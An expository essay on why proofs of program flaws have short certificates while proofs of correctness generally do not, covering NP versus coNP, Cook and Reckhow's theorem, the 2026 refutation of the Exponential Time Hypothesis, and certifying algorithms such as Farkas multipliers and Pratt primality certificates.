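# Why Correctness Lacks Short Certificates When Flaws Have Them

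## What is a short certificate, and why does a flaw have one?

In computational complexity theory, a *certificate* is a piece of evidence that lets a mechanical procedure, the *checker*, confirm a claim. Claims that something is flawed tend to have an obvious certificate. If a program gives a wrong answer, the certificate is an input on which it does so, and anyone who doubts the claim can run the program on that input. No single input can confirm the opposite claim, that the program gives the right answer on every input, and nobody knows a general way to write compact evidence for it. The difference matters to people who have to accept or reject work they did not do themselves, such as software, a chip design or a delivery plan.

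### A flaw that fits in 64 bits

Binary search, the standard way to look something up in a sorted list, repeatedly checks the middle entry and discards the half that cannot contain the target. The program keeps two positions, low and high, and for years Java's standard library computed their midpoint as (low + high) / 2. Both positions are 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If their sum is above that limit, it wraps round to a negative number, and the midpoint is negative too. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes this flaw in code Bloch had written himself. In Java the program stops with an error, and in C the same line has unpredictable effects.

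SBV, a verification library for the programming language Haskell, includes this midpoint function among its examples. Its automated solver searches for an overflow and returns low = high = 2,147,483,647, for which the machine's arithmetic yields a midpoint of −1. These two numbers, 64 bits in total, are enough to show that the function is flawed. A certificate that consists of one object like this is a *witness*. A sceptic can check it, without knowing who found it or how, by running the function once and comparing the result with the *specification*, the statement of what counts as correct behaviour. Here the specification is that whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the result equals the true average, rounded down.

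Testing every input to confirm that the repaired line, low + (high − low) / 2, never fails would take about 584 years at a billion trials a second, because two 32-bit inputs allow 2⁶⁴ combinations. Skipping the pairs that the specification excludes reduces this to about 73 years. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, did a similar calculation for a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion trials a second, that test would now take seven months, but a multiplier for two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs and would take around 10²² years to test. Each extra bit of input doubles the number of trials but makes a failing input only one bit longer.

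The claim of a flaw is "there is an x that fails", and the claim of correctness is its negation, "every x passes". One failing x proves the flaw, but one passing x does almost nothing to prove correctness. This is why Dijkstra remarked that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". The remark is a little too strong. Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying them all proves it correct. A function of one 16-bit number has 65,536 inputs, which a laptop can try almost instantly. The difficulty in proving that every x passes is therefore the number of cases, so a useful theory of certificates has to be about length.

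### NP and coNP

Complexity theorists call a certificate *short* if its length stays below a fixed polynomial in the length of the claim. If the claim takes n bits to write down, the certificate may take n² bits, or 5n³, as long as the same formula applies to every claim of that kind. The checker's running time must also stay below a fixed polynomial in n. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

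*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short, efficiently checkable certificates. In the definition that Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give, a question belongs to NP if there are a polynomial p and an efficient checker M such that, for every instance x,

the answer is yes ⇔ there exists a string u of length p(|x|) with M(x, u) = 1,

where |x| is the length of x. "Is 1,906,001 a composite number?" is an example from Beame, in *CSE 599S Course Notes*. The certificate is the line 1,906,001 = 1009 × 1889, which a reader can confirm by multiplying. "Is there a round trip through these cities shorter than k kilometres?" is another, and there the certificate is the list of cities in order.

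*coNP* is the class of questions whose "no" answers have such certificates. Arora and Barak show that the definition can equally take the form

the answer is yes ⇔ for every string u of length p(|x|), M(x, u) = 1.

The two patterns differ only in the quantifier. "Does this program break its specification on some 64-bit input?" fits the first, and "Does it meet its specification on every 64-bit input?" fits the second, provided that the program runs quickly and a quick test can compare each result with the specification. Both classes include every question that an efficient procedure can answer, because the checker can compute the answer without the certificate.

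The double arrow in the definition of NP means that every true claim must have a certificate that the checker accepts, and no false claim may have one. Arora and Barak describe a mistake that students make when they forget the second requirement. To certify that no assignment of values satisfies a formula, the students offer one assignment that does not satisfy it. Every unsatisfiable formula has such an assignment, but so do many satisfiable ones. Similarly, a log of passed tests does not certify that a program is correct, because a buggy program can produce one too.

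### Satisfiable formulas and tautologies

Theorists usually study the asymmetry in propositional formulas, which combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A formula is *satisfiable* if some assignment of truth values to its variables makes it true. Take

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

The assignment x = true, y = false, z = true satisfies the formula. To check this, we find one true part in each of the three bracketed clauses: x in the first, z in the second, and "not y" in the third. With a thousand variables, the certificate would be a thousand bits long and the check would be just as mechanical.

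Adding two more clauses, (not x or y) and (x or not y), makes the formula *unsatisfiable*. No single assignment can show that. The direct method is to list all eight assignments and name a clause that each one violates.

| x | y | z | A violated clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | x or y |
| false | false | true | x or y |
| false | true | false | x or not y |
| false | true | true | x or not y |
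| true | false | false | not x or y |
| true | false | true | not x or y |
| true | true | false | not x or z |
| true | true | true | not y or not z |

This table is a valid certificate, but such tables are generally long because n variables need 2ⁿ rows, as Heule (2022) notes in *Short Proofs in Strong Proof Systems*. This formula also has a shorter argument. The two added clauses force x and y to be equal, so the first clause makes both true, the second then makes z true, and the third makes z false. The hard question is whether every unsatisfiable formula has such a shortcut. Beame's slides, *An Introduction to Proof Complexity*, give a satisfying assignment as the proof of satisfiability, but the first entry under proof of unsatisfiability is a row of question marks.

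A *tautology* is a formula that every assignment makes true, so a formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Negating the five-clause formula gives the tautology (not x and not y) or (x and not z) or (y and z) or (x and not y) or (not x and y). The claim that a formula is a tautology is the simplest form of the claim "every x passes".

Tautologies can stand in for all of coNP because of *reductions*. A reduction from one question to another efficiently translates each instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. A question is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every question in the class reduces to it. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Cook gave the translation that the subject is built on. It describes a computing machine's run with true-or-false variables that record, for every time step, the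 symbol in each memory cell, the machine's state and where it is reading. Clauses require that the run starts from the given input, that each step follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, and that the run ends in acceptance. Each step touches only a few cells, so each requirement is small and the whole formula grows only polynomially with the length of the run.

We can apply this to a test that runs the midpoint function and accepts when the result violates the specification, leaving the 64 input bits as variables. A satisfying assignment of the resulting formula then gives a bad input and a record of the run that exposes it. If there is no bad input, the formula is unsatisfiable and its negation is a tautology. The same translation works for every question in NP, so satisfiability is NP-complete. Negating the formula makes it work for every question in coNP, so tautology is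 coNP-complete. A short certificate for every tautology would therefore give one to every correctness claim of this kind, because the checker could redo the translation and then check the certificate for the negated formula. According to Beame's notes, many of the most successful practical verification methods also work by reducing their questions to satisfiability.

Cook stated his theorem for tautologies, using a looser notion of reduction in which a procedure may query an imaginary oracle and reverse its answers. Under that notion, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable and deciding whether it is a tautology are equally hard. A program that decides satisfiability can also decide tautology if its user negates the formula and reverses the answer. The asymmetry appears only when someone who already knows the answer has to convince someone who does not.

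### Finding a witness and checking one

A short witness can take years to find. The midpoint bug was in Java's library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program, and in a respected textbook for two decades, even though the textbook's author had proved the code correct and tested it. The bug causes failures only on lists of roughly a billion entries or more, and Bloch remarks that nobody could imagine lists that long in the 1980s.

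For other questions, a certificate is hard to find even when someone looks for it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in an instant by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the group. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP can be solved efficiently, which would put it in P, the class of questions that a procedure can answer in polynomial time. The problem is still open. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, reports that OpenAI announced an algorithm in October 2026 that finds out whether a formula with clauses of bounded length is satisfiable in fewer steps than any exponential 2ᶜⁿ with a fixed c above zero. The number of steps still far outgrows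 every polynomial.

Deciding whether a witness exists is about as hard as producing one. Arora and Barak explain how to find a satisfying assignment using a fast decision procedure for satisfiability. The method sets the first variable to false and then to true, checks each time whether the simplified formula is satisfiable, keeps a value that works, and moves on to the next variable. For n variables, this takes 2n + 1 checks.

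### Which claims the asymmetry covers

A witness can prove a flaw only if the specification can be checked on a single instance. The midpoint rule can be checked this way, but "the program eventually stops" cannot, because no finite run shows that a program will run forever. A proof of correctness also depends on the specification. The textbook proof of binary search treated the sum of two positions as a sum of ordinary whole numbers, for which the code was correct. Bertrand Meyer, discussing the episode in Communications of the ACM, concludes that a correctness argument must cover programs as real computers execute them. Wayne says that people prove conformance to a specification, and that code which conforms can still have bugs.

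"Short" is also defined only for families of claims that grow without limit. It means nothing for a single program, since some polynomial is large enough to cover any one proof. Meyer's article belongs to a series that presents one plausible binary search after another. The first five are wrong, and a single failing case is enough to show this for each. Meyer believes the sixth, which contains Bloch's repair, is correct, and he asks the reader for an argument instead of a failing case. For the repaired midpoint line, the argument takes two sentences. If 0 ≤ low ≤ high, then high − low is neither negative nor too large, and adding half of it to low cannot give more than high. In exact arithmetic, low plus half the difference is the average, so the result is right for every permitted pair. SBV's solver proves the same thing automatically. Dijkstra drew a general conclusion from his multiplier,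 that we cannot get convincing evidence of correctness while we treat a mechanism as a black box, and that the evidence has to come from its internal structure.

Sometimes the structure helps much less. Atserias, in *Proof Complexity and Its Relations to SAT-Solving*, describes a 2016 theorem about splitting the positive integers into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with a² + b² = c². Such a split exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and recording it takes one bit per number, less than a kilobyte in all. No such split exists for the numbers up to 7,825, and the proof of this took up 200 terabytes, though a shorter one may exist. Theorists also conjecture, but have not proved, that some tautologies have no short certificates in any format, which they write as NP ≠ coNP. Arora and Barak report that most researchers believe this, on an intuition almost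 as strong as the one behind P ≠ NP.

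## Is it proved that correctness lacks short certificates?

No, it is still a conjecture, known as NP ≠ coNP. Proving it requires ruling out short certificates in every possible format, including formats nobody has thought of, while one good format would be enough to refute it.

### Cook and Reckhow's theorem

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow turned this observation into a theorem in 1979. They defined a *proof system* as an efficient checker that accepts some proof of every tautology and no proof of any other formula. The checker's time limit is a polynomial in the combined length of the formula and the proof, so proofs can be very long. They can also take very different forms, as Krajíček illustrates in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*. In a *Frege system*, the calculus of logic textbooks, each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. An algebraic system translates the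 clause "p or not q or r" into the equation (1 − p)q(1 − r) = 0, adds p² = p and the same equation for every other variable to force each to be 0 or 1, and shows that a formula is unsatisfiable by deriving 1 = 0. Even a whole axiomatic theory of mathematics can serve as a proof system, if a proof in the theory that A is a tautology counts as a proof of A.

The theorem is that NP = coNP exactly when some proof system has short proofs of all tautologies.

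Suppose such a system exists. A short proof is a short certificate that a formula is a tautology, so the tautology question is in NP. Tautology is coNP-complete, so every question in coNP translates into it and is in NP too. The certificates remain short because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. For the other inclusion, swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a question in NP gives a question in coNP. That question is therefore also in NP, so the original question is in coNP.

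Conversely, suppose that NP = coNP. The tautology question is in coNP, so it is also in NP and has an efficient checker M that accepts some short string u for every tautology and none for any other formula. M is a proof system in which u is a short proof of the tautology.

The second half of the argument doesn't require u to resemble reasoning. But according to Krajíček, a Frege system can efficiently simulate any proof system if it is given the right extra axioms, which form a sparse set of tautologies that an efficient procedure can recognise. So if a universal format for short certificates exists, textbook logic with a well-chosen list of additional axioms can serve as one.

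### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

If a question is in P, so is its opposite, because the same procedure decides the opposite question with its output reversed. If P = NP, the same holds for NP, so NP = coNP. A proof of NP ≠ coNP would therefore also prove P ≠ NP.

Nobody knows whether, conversely, P ≠ NP implies that some tautologies lack short proofs. All tautologies could have short proofs that are infeasible to find. In one of five scenarios that Krajíček lists as not yet excluded, a proof system has short proofs of every tautology, but there is no system into which proofs from every other system can be translated efficiently. P must differ from NP in this scenario, because if they were equal, an efficient procedure could recognise tautologies. That procedure would serve as such a universal system, since a translator could discard the old proof and keep only the formula. In the same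 scenario, every correct program whose results are quick to compute and test would have a short certificate, although its author may have no feasible way to write one.

### What oracles rule out

The question is still open partly because a large family of proof methods cannot settle it. Complexity theorists show this with *oracles*, imaginary devices that answer every question of some fixed kind in one step. A proof *relativizes* if it still works when all the machines in it can consult the same oracle. For example, the argument that P = NP implies NP = coNP relativizes, because a machine can reverse its output just as easily with an oracle as without one.

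In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay described an oracle that makes P equal to PSPACE, the class of questions answerable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, so this oracle makes those two equal as well. Other oracles make them different, so no relativizing proof can settle whether NP equals coNP. Baker, Gill and Solovay also found an oracle with which P ≠ NP but NP = coNP, so no relativizing proof can derive NP ≠ coNP from P ≠ NP.

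*The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, 2026) extends this to a possible shortcut for proving NP ≠ coNP. A proof system is *optimal* if its proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. If tautologies have an optimal system, we can prove NP ≠ coNP by finding tautologies without short proofs in that one system. Egidy constructed an oracle relative to which NP ≠ coNP and an optimal system exists. Egidy and Glaßer had earlier constructed one relative to which NP ≠ coNP and no optimal system exists. Relativizing methods therefore cannot be used to determine whether the shortcut is available, even if we assume NP ≠ coNP.

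These results limit which proof methods can work, but they are not evidence for either answer. Theorists have found other barriers to proving that certain problems need large circuits, but *Efficient adversaries* (2026) argues that these barriers seem to have little bearing on strong proof systems, because the formal links between the two subjects are missing.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

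Because no one has proved P ≠ NP, researchers have long relied on more precise conjectures about how slow the algorithms must be. Most concern *k-SAT*, which asks whether a formula can be satisfied when each of its clauses has at most k parts. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), 1999 | For some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps | False |
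| Strong version (SETH) | For every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps | False |
| Nondeterministic strong version (NSETH), 2015 | For every ε > 0 there is a k such that no checker, with any certificates, can confirm the negations of all unsatisfiable k-SAT formulas in 2^((1−ε)n) steps | False |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), 1990 | For every ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps | Open |

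OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026. The algorithm solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. It also counts the satisfying assignments. The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero, so for any fixed c above zero the exponent eventually drops below cn. A day later came Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input.

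Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Running times are awkward to express in Lean. Less than two weeks before the announcement, Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) described how complicated it was to formalise the obvious fact that a machine can combine a few strings bit by bit in polynomial time. A computer check also doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the intended one. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* compared the two statements and found the formal one correct, though for a slightly weaker bound that is still subexponential. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof.

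Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, outlines how Anthropic's version works. The algorithm reduces counting to a single large sum over a network of K nodes. An edge joins every two nodes and carries a string of bits, and each node has a table with a number for every combination of strings on its edges. Each choice of strings for all the edges picks out one number from each table, and the result is the sum, over all choices, of the product of these K numbers. Computing this sum directly takes about 2^S steps, where S is the total number of bits on the edges. The algorithm saves time by rewriting the condition that both ends of an edge hold the same string as a sum of positive and negative terms, each quick to evaluate in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and applies the same method to the merged network. Each level squares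 K and divides the running-time exponent per bit by √2. After j levels, log K is 2^j times as large and the exponent is smaller by a factor of √(2^j). This produces the √log n in the bound. The log log n comes from a preliminary step that replaces a formula with many clauses by a collection of sparser ones.

The gain grows very slowly with n. If we use logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant hidden in the O, the exponent for a million variables is still 0.97n. It reaches n/2 only when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

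The actual algorithms start to improve on *exhaustive search*, which tries all assignments, only at even larger input sizes. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameter choices how large an input must be before its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version in the main text is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A version in an appendix, which attains the stated bound, is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so both versions try all assignments on any formula that a computer could store.

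For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin reduced the size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older methods from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. Majdoddin also uses a lower bound for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's to estimate that none of them can give a gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

The result does not extend to all of NP with the same time bound. According to Computational Complexity, it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the translation into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) gives a general result, but its bound depends on the checker's running time. If guessing a certificate and checking it takes t steps, an ordinary algorithm can determine in 2^O(t/√log t) steps whether a valid certificate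 exists. Using Cook's translation directly does not achieve this, because the formula has about t log t variables and the extra factor of log t more than cancels the saving.

In a bug search, t includes the time to run the program under test. Trying every input takes 2^n times as long as one run, where n is the number of input bits. The new simulation can be faster only if the run is barely longer than the input, and then only for enormous inputs, so it does not help with a function like the midpoint calculation, which has 64 input bits.

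### A certificate of length zero

An algorithm that decides satisfiability by counting satisfying assignments can also check unsatisfiability. It accepts if the count is zero, so the certificate can be empty. The check takes 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps.

This is why NSETH was refuted along with the other two. Carmosino, Gao and colleagues proposed it as a limit on certificates of every kind in *Nondeterministic extensions of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and consequences for non-reducibility* (2015). For ε = 1/2, NSETH requires some k for which no checker, whatever certificates it gets, can confirm all the relevant tautologies in 2^(n/2) steps. But for every k, the new algorithm needs fewer than 2^(n/2) steps once n is large enough, so no such k exists.

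An empty certificate is as short as possible, but its checker is far too slow to count as efficient. Writing down the algorithm's entire run gives a proof in Cook and Reckhow's sense, because an efficient checker can follow it line by line. Unsatisfiable k-SAT formulas therefore have proofs of subexponential length, though the length still grows far faster than any polynomial.

Carmosino and colleagues had also shown that if 3-SAT formulas have such subexponential proofs of unsatisfiability, then some function computable in exponential time with an NP oracle has no linear-size circuits.

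The new algorithms bring us no closer to short certificates for correctness. A checker that needs no certificate runs in polynomial time only if the exponent is at most a constant times log n. For a million variables, log n is about 20, while the new exponent is close to a million. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) places the result on the *power index*, a scale that Stearns and Hunt introduced in 1990. The index is the smallest α, or more exactly the limit of the values of α, for which an algorithm runs in 2^(L^α) steps on inputs of length L. Polynomial time has index 0 and exhaustive search has index 1. The new algorithms also have index 1, because n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n^0.99 and every other power of n with an exponent below 1.

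The Satisfiability Hypothesis, that the index of satisfiability is exactly 1, is therefore still plausible. Brunner and colleagues show that many hardness results based on ETH still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents. The new algorithms are equally consistent with an analogous hypothesis about certificates, that some unsatisfiable formulas need more than 2^(n^(1−ε)) checking steps whatever certificate comes with them.

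### The reasons for believing NP ≠ coNP

One common reason concerns the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of classes of questions. A question at level k has k alternating quantifiers over short strings, followed by an efficient test. It can start with "there is", as in "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ …", or with "for every". NP and coNP make up level one. "Is there a shorter program that gives the same output as this one on every n-bit input?" belongs to level two, provided both programs run quickly. The hierarchy *collapses* to level k if every question at the higher levels can also be written as a question at level k.

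If NP = coNP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to NP. The claim that a particular shorter program agrees with the original on every input would then have a short certificate. The program and that certificate would together certify that an equivalent shorter program exists, which would put the question of whether one exists in NP. Repeating this step from the innermost quantifier outwards brings every level of the hierarchy down to NP.

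Most complexity theorists believe that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, but using this belief as evidence for NP ≠ coNP is partly circular. An infinite hierarchy implies NP ≠ coNP, so it is at least as strong a claim, and it is also unproved. The argument is more useful for showing that a single good proof system would collapse the hierarchy.

The other common reason is that decades of work have not produced one. We got some indication of how far to trust such a record in October 2026. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why he believed various conjectures. He had two main reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people had tried and failed to solve satisfiability efficiently, and an efficient solution would carry over to everything in NP. He found the second reason more compelling.

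He had only the failed attempts and his own opinion as evidence for ETH and for two conjectures about everyday problems. One says that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n² steps, and the other says that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes about n³. All three conjectures have now been refuted. Carmosino and colleagues had defended NSETH similarly, arguing that researchers had studied many proof systems without showing that any of them did significantly better than exponential length for large k.

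There is more evidence than this for NP ≠ coNP. By Cook and Reckhow's theorem, if all tautologies had short proofs, everything in coNP would have short certificates, including the claim that two networks do not have the same structure. The refuted conjectures also made very precise claims about running times. Anthropic's algorithm for the three-number problem takes n^1.9992 steps instead of n², and the new exponent for 3-SAT is smaller than n by less than any fixed power of n. NP = coNP would require certificates of polynomial length where the best general method still takes almost 2ⁿ steps. The October refutations are a good reason to doubt conjectures about exact exponents, but a much weaker reason to doubt NP ≠ coNP.

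Krajíček notes that nobody can yet exclude the possibility that an ordinary Frege system, the kind of calculus found in logic textbooks, has short proofs of all tautologies, so it is also slightly misleading to say that there is no candidate system. Hardly anyone expects this, but researchers have proved that some tautologies need enormous proofs only for weaker systems. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes from the refutations that lower bounds which rest on no hypothesis have become more important, but no such bound that is strong enough is known for Frege systems.

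## When does a correct claim have a short certificate after all?

No known format gives every tautology a short proof, but many narrower families of correctness claims do have short certificates. The class *NP ∩ coNP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which both answers have short certificates. One example is whether the points of a *graph*, a set of points with lines between some of them, can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Such a colouring certifies "yes", and a closed loop with an odd number of lines certifies "no", because two colours cannot alternate all the way round it. Mehlhorn notes in *Certifying Algorithms* that the standard colouring method needs only a small change to output one of these certificates.

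Jack Edmonds illustrated the use of such certificates in *Minimum Partition of a Matroid into Independent Subsets* (1965) with a supervisor who asks an assistant for the best solution to a problem and for information that makes it easy to confirm that no better one exists. Edmonds called a theorem that guarantees such information a *good characterisation*. He added that the assistant may still have to work extremely hard to find the information.

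### Matchings and covers

Suppose a delivery firm has five drivers and five routes, and each driver knows only some of the routes.

| Driver | Routes the driver knows |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2 |
| Ben | 1, 2 |
| Cara | 2 |
| Dev | 3, 4, 5 |
| Eli | 1, 4 |

The dispatcher sends Ana on route 1, Ben on 2, Dev on 3 and Eli on 4. Cara stays at home and nobody drives route 5. To show that no plan fills all five routes, the dispatcher can list route 1, route 2, Dev and Eli. Each of the ten pairings in the table includes at least one of these four, since Ana, Ben and Cara know only routes 1 and 2. No driver or route can appear twice in a plan, so each of the four can be in at most one of its pairings, and no plan has more than four pairings.

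A set of pairings in which no driver or route appears twice is a *matching*, and a set of drivers and routes that includes at least one member of every permitted pairing is a *vertex cover*. König's theorem of 1931 guarantees that the largest matching and the smallest vertex cover have the same size in any graph whose points fall into two sides, such as drivers and routes. The best plan therefore always has a vertex cover of the same size to certify it. With 50 drivers and 50 routes there can be about 3 × 10⁶⁴ complete plans, but a checker needs to look at no more than 2,500 pairings to verify the certificate.

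The theorem fails for graphs without two sides. If any two of three people are willing to share a room, only one pair can be formed, but a vertex cover must include two people. Edmonds repaired the certificate in 1965 by also allowing it to include odd-sized groups. This works because a group of 2k + 1 people contains at most k separate pairs.

### Farkas's lemma and linear programmes

A similar certificate exists for any system of linear inequalities. Take these three:

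2x + y ≤ 4
x + 2y ≤ 5
x + y ≥ 4

We can rewrite the third inequality as −x − y ≤ −4. Multiplying the three inequalities by 1, 1 and 3 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −3, which is false. Any x and y that satisfied all three would also satisfy their sum, so the multipliers 1, 1 and 3 certify that no x and y satisfy all three.

*Farkas's lemma* says that such multipliers exist whenever a system has no solution. For a table of coefficients A and a list of limits b, exactly one of the following is true:

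- some x satisfies Ax ≤ b;
- some list of multipliers y ≥ 0 satisfies yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

They cannot both be true, because that would give 0 = yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb < 0. Proving that one of them is always true is harder. The multipliers are also short, because we can choose them as the solution of a set of linear equations no larger than the original system.

A *linear programme* is the problem of finding the largest value of a linear expression under such constraints. Suppose we want to maximise x + y under the first two inequalities. Multiplying each by ⅓ and adding them gives x + y ≤ 3, and x = 1, y = 2 reaches 3, so that is the maximum. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is itself a linear programme, the *dual*, and by the duality theorem its best bound equals the true maximum whenever there is one. The dispatcher's four names work in the same way, since they select four constraints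 of the form "this driver or route appears in at most one pairing", and adding these gives the bound of four.

The method fails when the variables must be whole numbers. The five-clause formula from the first table of assignments above shows why. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y ≥ 1, "not x or z" becomes (1 − x) + z ≥ 1, and the other three clauses translate similarly. The formula is unsatisfiable, so no choice of zeros and ones works. But x = y = z = ½ satisfies all five inequalities, so by Farkas's lemma no multipliers refute them.

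This formula has a short refutation of another kind. But the same translation turns every propositional formula written as clauses into an *integer programme*, a linear programme with whole-number variables. If every integer programme without a solution had a short certificate, all tautologies would have short proofs, and NP would equal coNP by Cook and Reckhow's theorem. The same reasoning applies to every NP-complete question, so none of them is in NP ∩ coNP unless NP = coNP.

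### A certificate that a number is prime

One divisor shows that a number is composite. The claim that a number is prime is universal, since it says that every smaller number above 1 fails to divide it. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, showed that it has a short certificate too. He used a test due to Édouard Lucas. A number n is prime if there is a number a such that

aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n, and
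for every prime factor q of n − 1, a^((n−1)/q) does not.

For n = 1009, we can take a = 11. The prime factors of 1008 are 2, 3 and 7.

| Power of 11 | Remainder on division by 1009 |
|---|---|
| 11¹⁰⁰⁸ | 1 |
| 11⁵⁰⁴ (for q = 2) | 1008 |
| 11³³⁶ (for q = 3) | 374 |
| 11¹⁴⁴ (for q = 7) | 935 |

The smallest exponent that gives remainder 1 must divide 1008. Every smaller divisor of 1008 also divides 504, 336 or 144, so the table excludes all of them. The first 1008 powers of 11 therefore leave 1008 different remainders, so these are all the numbers from 1 to 1008. None of them shares a factor with 1009, because multiplying any of them by 11 enough times gives remainder 1 again. So 1009 has no divisors except 1 and itself.

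The checker must also know that 2, 3 and 7 are prime. Otherwise it could accept a false certificate for 341, which is 11 × 31. The power 2³⁴⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 341, and if the checker accepted 340 as a prime factor of itself, the only other test would be that 2³⁴⁰ᐟ³⁴⁰ = 2 does not leave remainder 1, which is true. Pratt's certificate therefore includes a certificate for each prime factor p of n − 1, which includes certificates for the prime factors of p − 1, and so on down to 2. Apart from 2, the whole tree contains at most log₂ n primes, and repeated squaring makes each power quick to compute. Wimmer and Noschinski (2013), in *Pratt's Primality Certificates*, gave a machine-checked proof that the system is correct and its certificates are short. In 2024 they added a verification of primes from two published cryptographic standards.

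### Programs that certify their answers

Software engineers can use two-sided certificates to avoid having to trust a complicated program. In 1993 somebody sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, the developers of the algorithm library LEDA, a graph and a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. LEDA had reported that no such drawing existed. It gave users only a "no", with nothing to check, although every correct "no" has a certificate. Kuratowski proved that every graph that cannot be drawn without crossings contains a stretched copy of one of two small graphs, and that copy can serve as the certificate.

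Mehlhorn also shows that the commercial system Mathematica 4.2, when asked for the smallest x with x = 1 and x = 2, answered 2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0 = 1, so Farkas multipliers would have exposed the error at once. In *Certifying and Repairing Solutions to Large LPs*, Dhiflaoui, Funke and colleagues observe that the leading solvers for large linear programmes also gave no guarantee that their answers were optimal or even close. Their tool checks a solver's proposed solution and its dual in exact arithmetic.

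In *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues surveyed this approach and developed a theory of it. A *certifying algorithm* takes an input x and returns an output y with a certificate w, and a simple checker checks whether w proves that y is correct for x. Even if the program has many bugs, a correct checker will reject every wrong answer. Mehlhorn points out that the program's maker can even keep the program secret and publish only the checker.

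A certificate for a program's answer covers only that answer to that input. A claim about all of the program's inputs needs something else, such as a condition that every step of the program preserves. The certificate can also depend on an assumption about the input. For example, binary search can justify "not in the list" with two neighbouring entries, one below the target and one above. These entries prove that the target is missing only if the list is sorted, and checking that takes much longer than the search.

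### From certificates to fast algorithms

Pratt remarked in 1975 that primality was one of very few questions for which both a yes and a no answer had short proofs, but nobody knew an easy way to find them. Researchers have since found fast algorithms for several of these questions.

| Question | Certificates for both answers | Polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Does a linear programme have a solution? | around 1950 | 1979 |
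| Is this number prime? | 1975 | 2002 |
| Who wins this mean-payoff game? | 1979 | 2026 |
| Who wins this parity game? | 1991 | 2026 |
| Does this number have a factor below k? | 1975 | none published |

In a *mean-payoff game*, two players, Max and Min, move a token along the arrows of a graph forever. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses the next arrow when the token is there. Each arrow carries a number. Max wants the long-run average of the numbers to be high, and Min wants it low. The question is whether Max can guarantee an average of at least zero, whatever Min does.

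The claim that Max can keep the average from falling below zero covers infinitely many lines of play, but it has a short certificate because each player has an optimal strategy that always takes the same arrow from the same position. Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov use this fact in *A Combinatorial Strongly Subexponential Strategy Improvement Algorithm for Mean Payoff Games* to place the problem in NP ∩ coNP. Such a strategy is a list with one arrow for each position. To check Max's list, we delete Max's other arrows and look for a loop that Min can reach and whose numbers add up to less than zero, which a standard shortest-path method can do quickly. If there is no such loop, the average cannot fall below zero. A list for Min certifies the opposite answer in a similar way.

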